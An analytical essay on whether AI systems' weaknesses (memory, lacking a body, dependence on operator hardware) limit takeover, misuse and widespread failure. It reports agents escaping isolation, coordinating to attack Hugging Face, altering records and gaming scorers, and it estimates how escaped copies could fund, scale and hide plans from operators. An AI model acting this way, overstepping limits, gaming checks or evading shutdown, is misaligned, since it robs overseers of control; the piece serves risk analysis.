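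Results from real work are more modest. In OpenAI's own figures for October, reported by TechRadar, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 23% and 13% in March. The 35% is higher than the 21% or so that Ord's squaring rule predicts from a constant failure rate. But agents did far worse on short tasks than METR's horizons would suggest. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. Missing background is only one possible reason, since real tasks are also messier and harder to score.

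Models still find open-ended work difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such weak judgement would limit a long plan even if the agents had excellent notes, because someone has to decide whether each stage has worked.

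### When the notes are wrong

External memory preserves mistakes as well as knowledge. If an instance writes down a false conclusion, later instances may build on it without seeing the evidence. Suppose each session has a 5% chance of adding a serious error to the notes, and nobody corrects the errors. After 20 sessions, the chance that the notes contain at least one is 64%.

Someone can also plant false entries in an instance's notes. A hostile web page normally affects only the session that reads it, but if the instance copies the text into its notes, every later instance that relies on them may be affected too. A new instance has no other memory to compare an entry with, whereas a person who found a forged page in her diary might notice that the events never happened. Operators can record where each entry came from, restrict who may change the important ones and recheck old claims, but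 all of this takes time. They can also wipe the notes, which removes the useful entries along with the false ones.

Notes can also expose copies that are plotting against their operator. Unlike human conspirators, who can keep a plan in their heads, the copies have to leave it as text, usually on hardware the operator controls. The operator can read, delete or change it, much as AISI's researchers changed Mythos 5's summary of its own work. The copies could disguise the plan as ordinary notes, but later copies would then have to recognise the disguise, either from another note or from some tendency in their shared weights.

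### How long forgetting will last

Some forgetting is unavoidable. People forget too, and any worker who hands off a job leaves something out. AI instances are worse off only if they hand off work more often than people do or leave worse notes.

The fixed weights and the limited window come from how current models are designed. Larger windows and better ways to search old notes would gradually reduce the problem, and a model that kept learning as it worked might remove most of it. The growth in time horizons suggests that much progress is possible even without such a model.

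The remaining limits on memory come from how instances are deployed. An operator could save full transcripts, stop wiping notes, or let thousands of instances share them, all with its existing models. Copies that had obtained their own storage could do the same without permission. Storage is cheap, so a shortage of records is unlikely to hold back a determined group for long. But more storage does not supply the judgement needed to choose what to write down and notice when an old note is wrong.

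## Acting without a body

Even with perfect notes, an instance can only produce text and commands. Sceptics conclude that AI without a body cannot do serious physical damage and cannot keep itself running without people.

Software can do physical damage without a body. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing how fast they spun. It could do this because software controlled the plant's machines. But Stuxnet could not have repaired a centrifuge or kept the plant supplied with electricity.

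So the upkeep claim can be true even though the harm claim is false. AI systems that shut down a country's power grid could cause a catastrophe and then stop running when the generators at their data centres ran out of fuel.

This dependence gives an AI system a reason for restraint only if it cares what happens afterwards. An agent that aims only to finish tonight's task has no reason to protect next month's electricity supply, and the agents in AISI's tests seemed to be of this kind.

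### Karnofsky's answer

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about those people, so he thinks we should worry about disembodied AI too.

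The comparison is a good reply to the harm claim, since spies and hackers already do damage in countries they never visit. It is a weaker reply to the upkeep claim, because people on another planet would grow their own food and run their own power stations, while Karnofsky's copies run in buildings on Earth and get their electricity and spare parts from the people they are fighting.

Karnofsky's solution is an "AI headquarters", a property with servers and factories that the copies control. They could use their earnings to expand it, and have people build robots with hidden back doors. In an essay on simulated humans, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he calls their lack of bodies "only a minor consideration" for their economic impact. He also says their society could remain stable for as long as they could keep their server running. Keeping the server running is the main difficulty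 for AI without bodies.

### Paying people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving and carrying things. Agents can already try this on RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job listings public on one day that month. Software had posted 99 of them, although a person may have been directing the software. One account wanted an item delivered to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

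The median listing attracted 29 applications and paid $25 per worker. But employers had filled only 0.8% to 2.4% of the places on offer, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, and only 14 listings required anyone to be at a particular location. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms before drawing general conclusions. The listings are good evidence that people will apply to work for software, but only weak evidence that software can get much done by hiring them.

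Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run real businesses, provides better evidence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Another agent advertised a barista job at a café, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon Labs says these businesses have no human decision-makers, but the company legally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay. It also signed the shop's lease and gave Luna a corporate credit card.

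People also caught many of the agents' mistakes. Luna forgot to schedule any staff for the shop's opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). An agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. The agent proposed using the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to the company's account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). When one of Luna's workers performed badly, Luna issued warnings for months before recommending dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

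So agents can hire people, at least when a company lends them its money and legal standing. Karnofsky's human allies could do the same for hostile copies. An AI system could hide a plot by splitting it into harmless-looking jobs, and workers on RentAHuman would not know they were working for software, since the site labelled nearly every employer as human. But working in secret would be harder, because workers who don't know what a job is for can't tell when the instructions make no sense. The café staff could correct the order because they knew the eggs were for customers to eat.

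### Persuading people

AIs can get people's help by persuading them as well as by paying them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

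Being digital seems to explain much of AI's advantage. In other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was also more persuasive on political opinions than elite debaters, including world champions. AI replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

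A donation still falls far short of sustained obedience. The participants gave away money they had just received, to a respected charity, at no risk to themselves. Someone who helps a hostile AI system may have to break the law and lie to friends for months, and anyone they confide in can talk them out of it. An accomplice with a 95% chance of staying loyal each week would have only about a 7% chance of staying loyal for a year.

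The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. The shift in political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. An AI system could keep talking to its accomplices, but the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect. They also didn't test spoken conversation, or persuasion by people the participants already knew and trusted.

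AI would not need to persuade the average person, however, because it could approach a million people at once and look for the few who are lonely, greedy or already sympathetic. If one in 10,000 agreed, it would have 100 accomplices. But the other 999,900 would also have received a suspicious proposal, and some of them would report it. Persuasion at scale is therefore better suited to aims that can be pursued openly, such as winning votes, than to a secret plot.

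### Skilled hands

Hired helpers can carry boxes, but some work requires manual skill that takes practice. If an AI system could talk an untrained person through such work, it would have far more people to choose from.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to complete biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

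So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. Participants with language models tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

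Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to show than to describe. But 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image. A better assistant might watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show the upper limit of what late-2026 models could do. On the other hand, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an AI system and its helpers would have to obtain.

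An AI system could hire experts instead of novices, but experts are scarcer, more expensive, and more likely to recognise what they are being asked to help with.

### Operating machines

Machines could replace human helpers entirely. Some are easy for software to use because engineers designed them to take electronic commands. An AI system can fly a drone or open a valve in a modern water plant this way, but repairing either one takes hands. Machines are therefore much more useful to an AI system today for causing harm than for upkeep.

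General-purpose robots are meant to close that gap. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *RoboChallenge* (2025) introduced a public test of such models on real robots, with 30 tasks and recorded demonstrations of each for training. In one track, a single model has to handle all the tasks for its type of robot. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 45% for the developers' own model and 37% for the next best.

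Robots do worse on tasks they haven't been trained on. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (October 2026) tested several leading models on such tasks, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of them. Models with quite different designs tended to fail in the same ways, so replacing one with another might not help much. Changes in the surroundings also matter. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), moving the camera or the objects usually causes more trouble than changing the lighting or the background. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) found that a small, older type of model succeeded in 18% of attempts in familiar settings and 8% in unfamiliar ones.

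Robots often complete part of a task but fail to finish it. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) analysed real-world tests in which a model called X-VLA reached at least a quarter of a task's milestones in 69% of attempts and at least three quarters in 17%, but finished the task in only 2.35%. Partial success is of little use in a repair, because a half-connected cooling pipe may be worse than a broken one.

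Developers claim much better results for some of their own models, usually after training them on the tasks being tested. *LM-X* (2026) reports an average of 73.5% on seven real-world tasks for the model it introduces, compared with 50.7% and 36.4% for two rivals that received the same training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) claims 92.5% on short, familiar tasks, and 82.5% on a test that used unfamiliar objects and gave partial credit. These figures rest on only 10 or 20 attempts per task. By contrast, in one set of ten real-world tasks in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), every model, including the developers' own, failed every attempt at three of the tasks.

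*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) points out that high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones. Even with a 92.5% success rate per step, a ten-step repair without retries would succeed only 46% of the time.

Factories use several million industrial robots, but most repeat fixed movements on parts that arrive in the same position every time. General-purpose robots are far rarer. Their makers' announcements of orders and production targets are poor evidence of how many do useful work. Some of those in use rely on remote human operators to steer them.

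### What keeps a data centre running

Software already manages much of a data centre's routine operation, but people do most of the physical work, inside the building and in the industries that supply it.

| Need | What software already does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balances supply and demand, switches to backup power | Repair power stations and lines, deliver fuel |
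| Cooling | Adjusts pumps, fans and valves | Fix leaks, replace pumps and filters |
| Working servers | Detects faults, moves work to other machines | Replace failed chips, disks and cables |
| New chips | Controls most steps inside a chip factory | Maintain and build the factory's machines, supply its materials |

Chips fail often, but software can work around many of the failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. According to Meta, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. If a tenth of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59% would still work after five years.

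Electricity would run out much sooner. Backup batteries typically last minutes, and generators often have enough fuel for a day or two. After that, a data centre needs fuel deliveries or a working grid, and most grids would not last long without crews to operate and repair them. Solar panels and large batteries could keep the data centre running for months or years, until something broke that no robot on site could fix.

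Replacing the chips is the hardest part. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines they depend on. These machines contain parts from thousands of suppliers, which need metals, glass, chemicals, transport and skilled workers. To do without people entirely, AI systems would need robots that could run much of an industrial economy and build and repair other robots.

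Copies of an AI can depend on people without needing them as allies. Power station workers already keep AI systems running without knowing which models use their electricity, and they would keep doing so during a plot they had not noticed. The need for upkeep would constrain the copies only if people refused to work, or if an attack left too few people able to work.

The upkeep claim is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI systems with today's robots could kill everyone and keep running. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they could defeat humanity in Karnofsky's sense, which also includes enslaving people. Copies that needed power station workers would have a motive to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them free.

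### Which parts are likely to last

Part of this weakness is inherent, since anything that acts in the physical world needs energy and materials. People depend on one another too, and hardly anyone could make a light bulb alone. But AIs depend on industry more than people do, because chips can't repair themselves and no one can make new ones without advanced industry. Human bodies heal themselves, and some people could live by farming if industry collapsed.

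Robots' clumsiness comes from how current systems are built and trained. *Colosseum V2* (2026) attributes their difficulty with new situations partly to a shortage of data. Models can learn about language and images from the internet, but there are comparatively few recordings of robots handling objects. Simulation helps, and each robot in use can provide more data, so progress could speed up as robots spread. Better general models may also help. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) found that closed-weight models led in all five areas it tested, including robot manipulation, where open-weight models completed far fewer tasks.

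How many machines AI systems can control, and whether they can hire people, depends on circumstances that companies and governments could change quickly by connecting existing models to more vehicles, factories and weapons. That would let AI do more harm long before it made AI self-sufficient, because self-sufficiency also requires new factories, mines and power plants, which take years to build.

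AI systems' dependence on people would also shrink gradually. If robots did 99% of the upkeep, the systems would still need people for the remaining 1%, but they would have to pay, deceive or threaten only about a hundredth as many.

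## Dependence on the operator's hardware

Without repairs or fuel deliveries, a data centre's instances would keep running until something essential failed or ran out, but the company that operates them could stop them within hours. This dependence looks like the most reassuring of the five weaknesses, as long as the operator notices the danger, accepts the losses from stopping, and controls every copy.

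### Easy to copy, hard to run

A model's weights are a file. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. It fits on an ordinary disk and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Running the model is much harder, because the hardware has to read a large part of that file for every token. GPT-5 is thought to use 50 to 300 billion weights per token. A disk that delivers five gigabytes per second would take 10 to 60 seconds to supply them, so an answer of a hundred tokens would take at least a quarter of an hour. Operators therefore keep the weights in the fast memory of specialised chips. Each chip typically holds 80 to 300 gigabytes, so a large model needs several, and operators often combine eight in a server. The instances on a server share one set of weights, and each needs extra memory only for its own text,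 so one server can run dozens of them.

A rough calculation shows how much the owner of the hardware matters. It uses these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Power for one eight-chip server | 10 kW |
| Instances per server | 50 |
| Rent per chip | $2 an hour |
| Length of a month | 730 hours |

Epoch AI's September ranking puts the largest AI data centre in operation at about 946 MW. That is enough power for 94,600 servers, which would run about 4.7 million instances.

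If some copies left their operator's systems and had a million dollars a month to spend, they could rent about 86 servers at $11,680 a month each (8 × $2 × 730), enough to run about 4,300 instances. Matching the large site would cost them $1.1 billion a month.

The number of instances per server is the least certain assumption, because it depends on the model and on how fast each instance has to work. But it affects both populations equally, so the site has about 1,100 times as many instances whatever the number is.

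An AI system that needs many copies therefore has a reason to stay on the operator's hardware. If it secretly used 1% of the large site, it could run about 47,000 copies, eleven times as many as it could run on servers rented for a million dollars a month. But the operator could shut them all down once it noticed. Copies on rented servers would be harder to find and stop, but there would be far fewer of them. Karnofsky's argument requires both a huge population and a base that humans cannot shut down. On the assumptions above, his 300 million copies would need 63 sites of this size, or $70 billion a month in rent.

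The number of copies outside could grow if they earned money. An instance costs 32 cents an hour to run. If each one earned and kept a dollar an hour, it could pay for itself and two more, and the population would roughly triple every month. Starting from 4,300, it would reach 4.7 million in a little over six months. At 50 cents an hour, this would take about 16 months, and at 32 cents the population would not grow.

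The faster scenarios assume that customers keep buying the work at the same price and that providers always have spare chips. They also assume that nobody asks who is paying, even once the bill exceeds a billion dollars a month. A few thousand escaped copies therefore seem much more plausible than a few million.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI had complete control of the hardware the agents ran on but did not know about the attack until a week after it ended.

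OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the agents' hacking skills, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the agents got past these controls on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They gained administrator-level access to some of these systems and downloaded private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its own customers' data.

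For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

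Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. This fits evidence from other tests in which agents overstepped their instructions to finish an assigned task.

The attack also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that copies would coordinate. These agents had different tasks but faced the same obstacle, and within days hundreds of them were working together without a human organising it. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that could help the rest, at the risk of failing their own tasks. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and tended to help their peers. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict,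 but it was good enough for a serious attack.

Activity fell on July 12, when many agents' runs ended at about the same time for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. OpenAI could not have ended the attack on purpose, because it had not yet linked the attack to its agents.

### Noticing that something must stop

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. OpenAI gives these dates:

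- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took the system offline, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later.
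- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On July 19, another alert revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems.
- On July 20, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

The final connection was partly luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

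Once OpenAI understood the problem, it immediately stopped the hacking tests, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On July 29, however, they found another version from the same family still running. Even an operator determined to switch a model off needs an accurate list of where it runs.

In another case, the delay was longer. On June 18, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this only in August, so for at least six weeks it did not know that it had anything to stop.

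A delay in discovering what AI instances are doing matters more when there are many of them. OpenAI discovered the July agents' role in the attack twelve days after they reached the internet. In that time, 4.7 million instances would work for almost 1.4 billion hours. If each instance did as much in an hour as a person, that would equal about 680,000 years of full-time work. A plan that could succeed before it was discovered would not require the instances to survive a shutdown.

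Noticing a problem also depends on records that agents may be able to change. METR found clear evidence of altered records in at least 96 of the transcripts. The changes were small tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scoring program rather than people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden changes. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

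The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

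Operators may not always be as slow as OpenAI was in July. OpenAI says the safeguards on its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and it has been extending similar monitoring to its research. But these agents made little effort to hide from people, and they discussed the attack at length in messages that investigators could later read. Agents that expected a shutdown and wanted to prevent it would probably leave less evidence, so better monitoring may still be too slow against them.

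### The pauses of 2026

Operators do stop systems when they are worried enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted important work in 2026, mostly after agents had acted without permission:

| Start | Company | What it paused or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Different for each project |
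| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had earlier said it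 would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found unknown software flaws and ways to communicate across barriers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on October 1. Its most advanced models now train with stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

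Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). No particular incident prompted the decision. The company also held back the general release of some new models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

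Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. But the post accepts that the company did postpone something, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

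The pauses are good evidence that companies can stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence about the hardest case, switching off a model that millions of customers rely on, because all of them affected research or future products. The model that drove the July attack was an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used. Anthropic released new versions of its top models in the same month that its training delay began.

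### What it costs to stop

Sceptics about the off switch argue that operators will become less willing to use it as they earn more from AI and as more people depend on it. A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose stopping a system costs its operator C. If the system is dangerous, leaving it on causes harm H, of which the operator bears a share s. An operator that considers only its own losses will stop the system if it believes that the probability of danger is greater than

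C / (sH)

Suppose the harm would be $100 billion and the operator would bear a tenth of it. If stopping an internal test costs $10 million, a 0.1% probability of danger justifies stopping. If the operator has to take its main product offline, at a cost of $1 billion, the probability has to exceed 10%. The operator would then ignore many warnings that would have led it to stop the test. Society bears the full harm, so it would want the product taken offline at 1% if nobody else lost anything from the shutdown.

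OpenAI wrote that its new security standards for research had caused "great cost and delays". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote of costly delays. His company has been accountable to public shareholders since November, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay, according to ABC News. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

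A company that pauses also loses ground to its rivals. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead would lose about half its lead in six weeks. It would lose much less ground if the law required all companies to stop under the same conditions. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

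Shutting down an AI system can itself do harm when people rely on it. If hospitals used one model to schedule operations and check prescriptions, switching it off without warning could injure patients. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this kind of dependence could gradually reduce people's control, but that delegating work does not make the loss permanent if people can still replace the system.

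An operator could often replace a dangerous model with an older one running on the same chips, so customers would lose some quality instead of the whole service. This works only if the older model does not share the flaw and customers have made sure their systems can use it. A hospital that tests its backup every month can accept a shutdown much more easily than one that has dismissed everyone who knew the old procedures.

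The argument that stopping becomes harder over time also leaves out the greater harm that more capable systems could do as they earn more. If C and H both grow tenfold, the operator needs no stronger evidence to stop than before. Laws that made operators pay for more of the damage would raise s and make them readier to stop. The cost of stopping becomes a growing obstacle only if revenue and reliance grow faster than the harm that operators expect to pay for.

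The losses from stopping a system also can't explain everything that went wrong in July. The operator would have lost little by stopping one hacking test on June 27, but its staff did not think that was necessary. An operator can fail to stop a system because it underestimates the danger.

### Copies outside the operator's control

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to switch the model off everywhere. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, copy them and remove the model's safety training. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If that gap persists, people will have about four months after a dangerous capability first appears before it reaches a model that nobody can withdraw.

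The gap may be wider than four months in some respects, because models with similar test scores can differ in other ways. The open-weight models in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, for example, were much easier to hijack than Google's best model. An open-weight model also needs hardware, so although its developer can no longer shut it down, whoever owns the servers can. Running millions of instances would require servers from large, conspicuous companies or from a government.

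Thieves could create the same problem with a frontier model. They would copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and changing a password would not get the copy back. Amodei says one of the main reasons Anthropic delayed training was to protect model weights better. After the July attack, OpenAI also moved the research model's weights into restricted storage.

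The consequences of a theft depend on the thief. Under the earlier assumptions, a criminal group with a million dollars a month could run about 4,300 instances. A government with its own data centres could run millions and would become their operator. The original developer could then do nothing, but the instances would still depend on the government's hardware.

AI systems might also copy themselves without human help. AISI has found that models are getting better at many of the skills this requires, but mostly in simplified tests. It cautions that these tests do not show that models could succeed under real conditions.

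If copies did escape, people would have to find them before stopping them. Suppose 4,300 instances were spread evenly across 20 server companies, and each company had a 90% chance of finding and removing its share. On average, 430 instances would survive. If the companies' chances were independent, the probability of removing every instance would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The survivors could rent more servers if they still had money. To prevent this, the companies would have to share information and block the accounts paying for the servers.

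### Which parts are likely to last

Every mind needs a body or a machine to run on, so physical dependence is inherent. People are vulnerable too, because a government can imprison or kill them. But a government has to find people one at a time, while an operator can stop millions of instances in one place, and an instance cannot leave its server unless it has another one to run on.

The amount of hardware each instance needs depends on its design, and better designs will reduce it. If efficiency tripled every year, the same million dollars a month would rent enough hardware for about 39,000 instances after two years. The operator could also run more instances on its own hardware, so it would keep its advantage in numbers. But a smaller population might then be enough for a particular attack, and smaller clusters of chips would be easier to hide.

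Who owns the hardware and holds the weights depends on circumstances that publication or theft could change in a day, without any advance in research. Operators could also gradually weaken their own control by letting AI systems manage data centres, watch other instances and decide which alarms matter, because the off switch would then depend partly on the systems it was meant to stop. An operator can avoid this by keeping a way to cut the power that no software controls and making sure someone on site knows how to use it.

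## What the weaknesses change for each route to catastrophe

The effect of a weakness depends on how the catastrophe comes about. An off switch, for example, helps against AI systems that rebel, but not against an operator who uses them to seize power.

### Three routes

- In an AI takeover, AI systems take power against human wishes, as in Karnofsky's scenario.
- In misuse, people use AI to seize power or cause mass harm, for example by staging a coup or making a biological weapon.
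- In a widespread failure, AI systems that society relies on go wrong in many places at once, either by themselves or because an attacker has hijacked them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks in a similar way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. But it counts both loss of control and ordinary unreliability as malfunctions. This section separates the two because unreliability makes an AI system worse at conspiring against people but more likely to cause accidents.

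The table compares an AI system that has each weakness with an otherwise identical system that doesn't.

| Weakness | AI takeover | Misuse | Widespread failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Slows: copies have to filter and check what they read, since one message could disable many of them. | Eases: a jailbreak can get plotters help that the developer trained the model to refuse. | Eases: an attacker can hijack many copies with the same text. |
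| Steering by prompts | Slows: copies with different prompts may have no common aim. | Eases: whoever writes the system prompt can put every instance to work on one plot. | Eases: one badly written instruction can misdirect every instance that receives it. |
| Lack of lasting memory | Slows: a long plan has to survive in notes that the operator can read. | Eases: an instance that handles one request can't see what a hundred of them add up to. | Eases: a fresh instance can repeat a mistake that another made yesterday. |
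| Lack of a body | Blocks or slows: copies can't yet do without the people who maintain data centres, but might pay or deceive them. | Slows: plotters still need people for most physical work. | Leaves unchanged: a faulty system can do damage through the machines and accounts it already controls. |
| Dependence on the operator's hardware | Blocks: an operator can stop every copy it controls, if it notices the danger in time. | Eases or slows: a plotting operator has full control, but an honest one can cut off plotting customers. | Eases: a fault at one provider can stop every service that runs on its hardware. |

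### Why takeover is hit hardest

Rebelling copies have to overcome their weaknesses with whatever resources they can get. Human plotters remember the plan, can do physical work, and may own the hardware, so they can make up for most of the copies' weaknesses.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw a similar distinction in their formulas for catastrophic risk. In their formula for AI takeover, the risk depends partly on how independently a system acts, how long it can keep operating and how well it plans. Their formula for misuse includes none of these factors, because a system can add to a person's abilities without doing much on its own. Both formulas are sketches with no data behind them, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a factor they left out may still matter.

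Two of the weaknesses could also help a takeover, since hostile copies could hijack people's defences and write their own aims into the prompts of new copies. But only copies that already had a hostile aim and some freedom to act on it could benefit.

Real cases of misuse are already on record. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, concludes that misuse, threats to reliable information and risks to critical systems are already more pronounced than other dangers of frontier AI. This fits the table but is weak evidence about catastrophes, because most recorded incidents are small and a competent takeover attempt might leave no record until it succeeded.

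AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests in every system AISI tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system, but more than seven hours from another released six months later. Developers can therefore make misuse much harder, at least for models whose weights are not public. Someone who gets answers must still make a weapon, and in the laboratory trial with novices, access to language models brought no clear benefit.

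### When everyone relies on the same models

Unreliability that would ruin a conspiracy can still cause a widespread failure, because such a failure doesn't need a plan. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that when copies of one model fail together, their agreement may look like confirmation. For example, an operator who has three instances of the same model check each payment may think that three independent reviewers have approved it.

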